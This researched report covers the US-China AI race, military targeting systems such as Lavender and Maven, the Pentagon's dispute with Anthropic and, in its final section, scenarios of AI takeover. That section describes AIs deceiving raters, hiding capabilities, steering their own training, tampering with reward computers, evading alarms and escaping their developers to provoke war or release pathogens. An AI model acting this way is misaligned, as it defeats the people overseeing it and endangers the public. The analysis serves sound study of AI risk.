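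In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely in AI, partly for the sake of safety, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). On this view, a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its AI safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches competent people at most mental tasks.

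President Trump seems to have accepted the claim, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Governments that see a threat to national survival usually take on extra powers. But his administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and removing such barriers leaves fewer outsiders able to catch a company's mistakes.

Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that China would not attack before America won and that an American government with a lead would use that lead to work on safety. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and companies tied to the United States created almost all of the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, whose commercial interest in lighter rules is a reason to check the claim that China is racing but does not make it false.

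### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats both AI itself and the rival who might own it as threats. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI summarise the argument in *AI and International Security* (2026): one state might come to dominate the others or lose control of its AI, and the other states could accept neither.

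Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore propose that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. If Chinese intelligence learned that an American company was close to superintelligence, China could disrupt the project with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, strike the data centres. Knowing this, American leaders would hold back, and China would hold back for the same reason. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal study of AI races, the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the two countries.

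The threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and can reliably damage it. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another over an activity that looks harmless, although a government might take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the defence analyst Karl Mueller considers how to prevent such attacks. One of his options is to harden and hide AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail. This would undermine the balance that *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on, because a state can't deter a project it can neither find nor damage. A hardened data centre might also be more difficult to shut down from outside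 if people lost control of the AI running in it.

In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country escape nuclear retaliation, because its enemy could use decoys, move weapons around or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, falling behind in AI is much less dangerous than Aschenbrenner feared. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could still lead to war.

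### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or countries. The model has five variables:

- *n*, the number of teams
- *c*, a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*
- *μ*, the importance of capability compared with taking risks
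- *s*, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- *e*, enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

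Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. B can beat that score by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it nearly a 30 per cent chance of success. If it doesn't, it gets nothing, since it regards A's success as worthless. To stop B, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. B could equal that only by taking no precautions, so A wins the race, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

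If enmity is only 0.5, A can keep its safety level at 0.6. If B lets A win, B has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, or 0.3 on average. To undercut A, B would need a safety level just below 0.3, so it has nothing to gain. The chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In general, when both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

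B never wins in either case, and the danger comes from what A does to stay ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind, as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be "dead than Red". But the risk can be large even without extreme hatred. In the example, A accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster even though both teams would much prefer a rival's success to a disaster.

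Averaging over all possible capabilities, with *μ* set to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

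In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity always reduces the risk. They suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. A promise to share the gains might also help, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that commit to giving away much of any enormous profit.

More teams usually increase the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

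More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand. Each cut in safety then improves a team's odds of winning only slightly, and makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway. But a leader that can see a close rival knows it must cut safety deeply to stay ahead.

This seems to conflict with Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in which AI companies slow down to a jointly chosen pace if they all publish every discovery at once. But Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn only how far ahead the others are, while Gan's companies receive the discoveries themselves, so nobody can get ahead. In these models, complete sharing would end the race, but spies who only report a rival's progress may make it more dangerous.

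Secrecy has another drawback if the teams are countries. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's AI can lead governments to miscalculate, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. She is concerned with war, whereas Armstrong and colleagues measure the risk of an AI disaster. Secrecy could therefore make an AI disaster less likely but war more likely.

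### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a rough idea of one another's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and are unsure how safe their own systems are. They also adjust their choices as the race goes on, while the model moves straight to the point where no team would gain by changing its choice.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that these adjustments matter. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The greatest danger might then come from a losing team, whereas the model's weaker team never wins when capabilities are public. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that automatic nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing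 ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. But the experiment was a game with an artificial prize, so it is only modest evidence about how governments would behave.

The model also leaves out treaties, inspectors and sabotage. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, though a company whose customers demanded reliable AI might gain from being careful. Above all, it assumes that the teams are racing, so it can't show whether the United States and China are racing.

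### An arms race or a contest over adoption?

Scharre disputes the label "arms race". In the notes to their October 2025 interview, Rodriguez summarises his argument that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget and that the real contest is over which military can learn to use it well. The history of tanks gives some support for this view, since armies that had them still had to work out how to use them. National security experts also often told Pruet and colleagues that adoption was the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

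The 1 per cent figure shows that AI is not yet a large item of military spending, but it leaves out what private companies spend on models that an army might later use. Software can also change how an army fights without costing much. Scharre himself fears an arms race in speed, which a country could join while spending very little.

The political scientist and entrepreneur Charles Ferguson takes the opposite view of the label. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), he argues that military power will increasingly depend on AI and vast numbers of drones, and that great powers will need to invest on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes. His main complaint, though, is that the United States is not doing so. He puts the Pentagon's plan for 300,000 drones by 2027 at about a twentieth of Ukraine's production, and blames rigid institutions for the shortfall. He also calls the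 political and organisational ability to deploy these systems perhaps the most important source of military power. He and Scharre largely agree on what holds armies back.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to build it first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200. But China could start racing if it came to believe that the United States already was.

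### What the two governments did in 2026

In September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The White House accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September fits that position. Gan notes that the accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In his model it therefore does not slow the race, although the audits could make each system safer.

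A few days before the accord, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Yet according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House had claimed that the leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence".

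The incident channel could help in a flash war fought with missiles, because governments would have some time to talk. It would help much less in a cyberwar.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

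Six days later, the Trump administration tightened its chip controls. The rule requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies can't use them through data centres there. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures.

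After that meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes this wording from a television interview. The Chinese state news agency reported Xi as saying, more generally, that AI should remain under human control. "Major" is also vague, so a navy could count launching a drone swarm as a major action without counting the choice of each target as one.

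Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping such a promise. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often practically identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies should agree on features that would distinguish military systems, such as separate hardware. Ferguson thinks reliable verification is nearly impossible.

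Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that America opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. This doesn't by itself prove that he was racing China, because a president might refuse to slow AI down just to keep the economy growing. Export controls are better evidence because they cost American companies sales, so they make most sense for a government that wants to keep China behind.

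Even so, the controls don't seem designed by a government that thinks national survival is at stake. Trump reportedly put off tougher limits and said it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. According to HeadTopics, he suggested that he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips within about three years, once newer chips had overtaken them. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their governments are competing for a technological lead while trading and talking, which in Armstrong and colleagues' terms suggests an enmity well below 1. But the talks have produced no agreed limit on speed, and friendly relations with China don't give a company more time when it is under pressure to release a faulty model.

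### Which scenarios survive without a race?

Some scenarios would be much less convincing without a race between great powers. A government has little reason to sabotage a foreign AI project unless it thinks the winner could dominate it or lose control of the AI. The military project that Turchin and Denkenberger describe, whose owners want AI to give them power over everyone else, also depends on a state seeking dominance.

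A flash war requires two armed forces that fear each other, but their countries need not be great powers or be trying to build superintelligence. Ferguson expects many second-tier countries to acquire AI-directed drones. Two of them with a disputed border could automate their defences and blunder into a war even if the United States and China were on good terms.

Even without a technologically advanced enemy, officers could start approving targets they can't check. An army fighting insurgents might adopt targeting software because it has too few analysts, then lose the ability to work without it. A scenario in which a warning system gives a false alarm also requires only an enemy who might attack.

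In *AI 2027*, the race helps explain the committee's vote to keep using Agent-4 and is the main reason generals later take people out of the loop. But the fault in Agent-4 comes from its training, before the vote. Without a foreign rival, the generals would have much less reason to hand their weapons over to AI, though the company could still lose control of its AI.

American companies can also race each other. Gan's model has three competing companies and no foreign government. When the companies race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The racing figures are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and the size of the improvement depends on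 them. But the model shows how commercial competition alone could cause the haste that military scenarios usually attribute to competition with China.

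## How much have armed forces handed to AI since 2024?

Since 2024, armed forces have given AI a large role in finding targets, and some drones now steer themselves for the last seconds before impact. Investigators believe one Russian drone also chose its own target. As far as the public record shows, people still approve most attacks, although some have had only seconds to decide. How much control people keep depends on which decision the AI makes, who can override it, how long that person has to act, and whether the force could operate without the AI.

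### Finding targets

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

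The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check each target independently. The disagreement remains unsettled because the officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) notes that civilian deaths soared while American technology companies were helping Israel track targets. This does not show how many deaths the software caused, because commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept.

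If the officers' accounts are accurate, limiting the check to 20 seconds was a choice. They said the army often struck people at home, so it did not face the time pressure of an incoming missile.

The software company Palantir builds the American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and marks possible targets. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in the Middle East. She said people checked every suggestion. A tool that recommended weapons and the order of attack often did worse than people.

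Later that year, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match the targeting staff of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 Iraq war. Her comparison drew on army exercises, so it may not hold in combat. But it suggests that without Maven, the army would need many more trained analysts or have to accept far fewer targets.

Armed forces have since begun using language models for this work. Anthropic's model Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks and supported operations in the 2026 war with Iran, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The report does not specify which tasks Claude performed. It also mentions a strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon's ongoing investigation of the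 strike is not evidence that AI proposed the target.

Some targeting experts hope that more automation would prevent mistakes. For instance, software could compare each target with public maps and alert a person to anything odd. Such alerts would help only if someone had time to read them, and critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

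In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV, the new text says that a person currently initiates each action, and it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI output. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

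The official's answer is about the present and the doctrine is about the future, so they don't contradict each other. But the change would be large, because an attack that an officer has to start doesn't happen if the officer is distracted, while one that the officer only monitors goes ahead.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Ukrainian pilots often lose contact with their drones near the target because Russian jammers block the radio signal. Terminal guidance software takes over at that point. The pilot marks a truck on the video, and the drone keeps the truck in view and steers into it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate of such strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

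Here a person still chooses the target and AI handles only the steering. The pilot can call off the attack while the radio link works. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the link has failed, nobody can stop the drone in those 20 seconds, even if the driver of the targeted vehicle gets out and surrenders.

Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to estimates in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The figure shows how much Ukraine depends on drones, but it is little evidence of dependence on AI because it includes drones that people fly all the way to the target.

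On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then picked the exact target, probably some propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to recognise objects by sight. If the investigators are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition. But people chose the place, and the drone destroyed itself in the attack, so it could not go on to resist anyone.

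The United States has moved more slowly than it planned. Its Replicator programme, begun in August 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Press reports put the number fielded by the deadline in the hundreds, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a much larger effort, an Autonomous Warfare Command that will supply drones and robots to the whole military. It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service will set up its own branch.

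The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command should be fully working in October 2027, according to Kommersant's *Хегсет объявил о создании командования по развитию автономного оружия*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the command's organisers had set deadlines for the next steps. The new command is evidence that the Pentagon wants many more autonomous weapons, but it does not show how many decisions those weapons will make.

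### Chatbots and agents

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Much of this use is probably drafting text or summarising documents such as maintenance manuals.

The Pentagon's plans are more ambitious. In a January 2026 memo, it promised an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In June it announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. The agents could still heavily influence those decisions if they select the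 information that commanders see.

In the table below, the last column is a judgement based on how each force worked before it had the system.

| System | What the AI decides | Who can override it | Time available | Could the force work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Whom to suggest as a target | An intelligence officer | About 20 seconds, by the officers' account | Yes, with fewer targets |
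| Maven | What to mark as a possible target | Analysts and commanders | Not public | Yes, but more slowly or with far more staff |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | How to reach a target the pilot marked | The pilot, until the link fails | Seconds, or none under jamming | Yes, with more misses |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | Apparently, which object to hit at a chosen site | Not known | Not known | Yes, with piloted drones |
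| Chatbots on GenAI.mil | What to write or summarise | The user | Usually as long as the user wants | Yes |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. AP reports that Hegseth insisted the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

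Talks collapsed in the winter, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work. The government normally uses this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The military still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

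Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked the first, finding that it was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person".

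Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate in battle. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent.

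The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough to uphold the designation that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, so this reasoning could apply to other developers too.

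The second designation remains in force. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

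The Pentagon never persuaded Anthropic to drop its restrictions, so it stopped buying from the company for the disputed uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". A government can therefore avoid one developer's limits if another developer offers similar AI on the government's terms. But if all the leading developers kept the same limits, excluding them would leave the armed forces with weaker AI.

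The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, extends the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or substantially change an AI system that the military relies on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes it as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit government use. The text is somewhat narrower, since it applies to companies that repeatedly act contrary to the policy and allows waivers of up to a year.

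The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. This directly addresses loss of control. But because of the ban on company switches, a developer that discovered hidden aims in a model in military use would have to convince officials, possibly during a war, before it could shut the model down.

### The rules now in force

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

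The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or set a minimum time for a person to think. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, identifies disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as another gap. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 wording still appears to apply.

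Congress may legally require that humans keep authority over lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly added such a provision to the annual defence bill in June, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put firm limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Internationally, governments agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September, and Outlook India reports that a UN conference in November was to consider what to do next.

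In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement was only a joint political statement, with no inspections or penalties. It did not cover warning systems, so AI could still produce a false alarm that a human then acts on. Bessent described a broader promise after the Shenzhen summit, but neither government has published a binding text of it.

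In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ, and four said their system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to represent the rest.

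The GAO's findings about the Pentagon's AI oversight office are firmer. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its 10 posts, and officials did not expect to fill the others, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

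### Which early steps have happened?

The officers' accounts of Lavender closely match the scenario in which people approve what they can't check. The new targeting doctrine justifies taking people out of individual decisions by pointing to the enemy's speed, and this reasoning resembles Scharre's account of how a flash war begins. Understaffed oversight makes either problem harder to notice.

There is no public evidence of later steps, such as two armies' autonomous systems escalating against each other, an AI system refusing an order to stop, or AI commanding large forces or running the supplies they need. Some senior officers are also cautious. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining targets, but only if people were confident that it would direct violence where they intended.

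The removal of Claude is mixed evidence about how much armed forces depend on AI. The Pentagon set 30 September as its deadline for ending all work with Anthropic, almost seven months after the designation. Legal and contractual delays may explain much of that time. A military that switches to another company's model can do without the first company but may still depend on AI.

Much of this question can't be settled from public information. The public doesn't know how long American officers spend on each of Maven's suggestions or how often they reject one. The latest targeting doctrine is unpublished, and the June memorandum provides for a classified annex. Even less is public about cyberweapons, where armed forces have the strongest reason to let AI act alone. Outsiders learned what the drone in Zaporizhzhia could do largely because investigators recovered its computer from the wreckage.

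## What if control slips inside the AI company first?

There is no public record of a military AI system refusing an order to stop, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Writers had been describing failures inside AI developers for more than a decade. A recent example is *AI 2027*, which features a misaligned AI called Agent-4. In some of these scenarios the AI escapes, while in others it behaves well until its developers release it.

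### Bostrom's treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a world in which AI runs cars, trains and military drones. Accidents become rarer as the software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a much more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect anything outside. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so the researchers let it out, and it turns on them.

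The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. The AI has a goal that people would stop it from pursuing if they knew about it.
2. While the AI is weak, people can switch it off or change its goal, so cooperating serves the goal best.
3. The AI understands this.
4. Once it is strong enough, it can achieve more by force than by cooperating, and people can no longer stop it.

If all four are true, the AI will pass every test and then attack. Its test results won't reveal the danger, as with the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's Part II.

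The fourth premise combines taking things by force and resisting shutdown, two abilities that the Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* lists separately. An AI might be able to resist shutdown, for instance by hiding a copy of itself, long before it could take much by force. People would then have lost control of a system that was still too weak to rule anyone.

The third premise may not hold in the early stages. An AI that is still too weak to win has to be good at planning to hide its goal. If it planned badly, it might reveal the goal and so warn its makers.

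But Bostrom also describes a turn that requires no early deception. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by being helpful, so a search for bad intentions would find none. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

In Bostrom's scenario, researchers release the AI from its sandbox, so it doesn't have to break out. By then, people trust it partly because of civilian and military systems such as safer cars and more accurate drones. If the AI is still too weak to overpower everyone after its release, it may keep hiding its plan.

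### How ordinary training could produce such an AI

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how a company could create this danger with familiar methods. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, such as writing software and giving business advice. People rate much of its work, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high ratings.

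Cotra assumes that Magma keeps building the most powerful AI it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce an AI that can do science by itself, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. Under these assumptions, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She doesn't claim that companies will really be this careless.

Alex learns how its training works and what its raters like. The raters sometimes make mistakes, and then Alex scores higher by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by keeping quiet. She calls this behaviour "playing the training game". More careful raters and trick questions would remove some opportunities to deceive, but Alex could still look for those that remained.

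This does little harm in the laboratory, since people often flatter and mislead their employers too. The danger grows when Magma connects hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to the internet and has them do research. The copies design better chips and software, which allow Magma to run more and better copies. Magma's staff can no longer follow the details, so they reward Alex according to crude measures, such as whether profits are rising. Eventually Alex could get more reward by seizing the computers that record its rewards than by doing what people want.

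Magma might catch an early attempt and punish it, which Cotra expects would make Alex more patient. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Alex expects a reward of 0.8 if it carries on working, 1 if a takeover succeeds and 0 if it fails. Attempting a takeover then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of success exceeds 80 per cent. If Magma changes the reward for failure to −3, that threshold rises to 95 per cent. The punishment gives people more time, but any eventual attempt is more likely to succeed.

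Alex might instead come to care about people, or think it wrong to take power. Cotra replies that an AI with kind aims would still have had to mislead its raters to get the highest score, so training gives little reason to expect kind aims over others. This argument is weaker if honesty and high ratings rarely conflict, because an honest AI would then score almost as well. She accepts that a wish to help would raise Alex's score early in training, and says she isn't confident of her conclusion.

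### Two stories in which the AI also gets out

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a model called U3 that automates research inside its company. Staff can't follow its internal reasoning and worry about its aims, but they largely ignore these worries because commercial and foreign rivals are close behind. U3 appears cooperative while it secretly takes control of the company's computers. It later spreads outside the company, manipulates the United States and China into a war, and releases engineered germs.

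In *AI 2027*, governments put the AI in charge of weapons, whereas U3 gets two armies to fight each other without needing to command either. A rule that kept people in charge of every weapon wouldn't prevent this if those people believed false information.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a similar story about a company called Galvanic and its model, Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares believe humans will lose control by default if anyone builds superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

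AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video version, includes passages from the book. Sable runs on 200,000 chips for 16 hours and thinks in long lists of numbers. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much. Galvanic has worked hard to train its models not to escape, and its methods all worked on earlier ones. But Sable develops new ways of thinking, and an alarm that should go off does not, because Galvanic tested it on a different kind of AI.

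Sable also hides what it can do. It solves some of the mathematics problems Galvanic sets but leaves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because a proof would attract attention. It repeats certain thoughts as it works so that the next round of training will strengthen them. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and tamper with a smaller model the company is making. Sable also builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a pandemic follows later in the story.

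| AI | How it gets out | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's AI | Researchers release it | Enough power to overcome any resistance |
| Alex | Magma connects many copies to the internet | Laboratories and factories that carry out its designs, then enough force to defend its data centres |
| U3 | It controls its company's computers, then spreads | Outside computers, germs and two armies it can set against each other |
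| Sable | Copies run outside Galvanic | Outside computers and biological laboratories |

These AIs start without armies, and they can't stay in power with only their developers' computers. As in *AI 2027*, each would need a robot workforce before it could survive without humans. Control may therefore first slip inside the company, but whether the AI can do without people depends on civilian industry.

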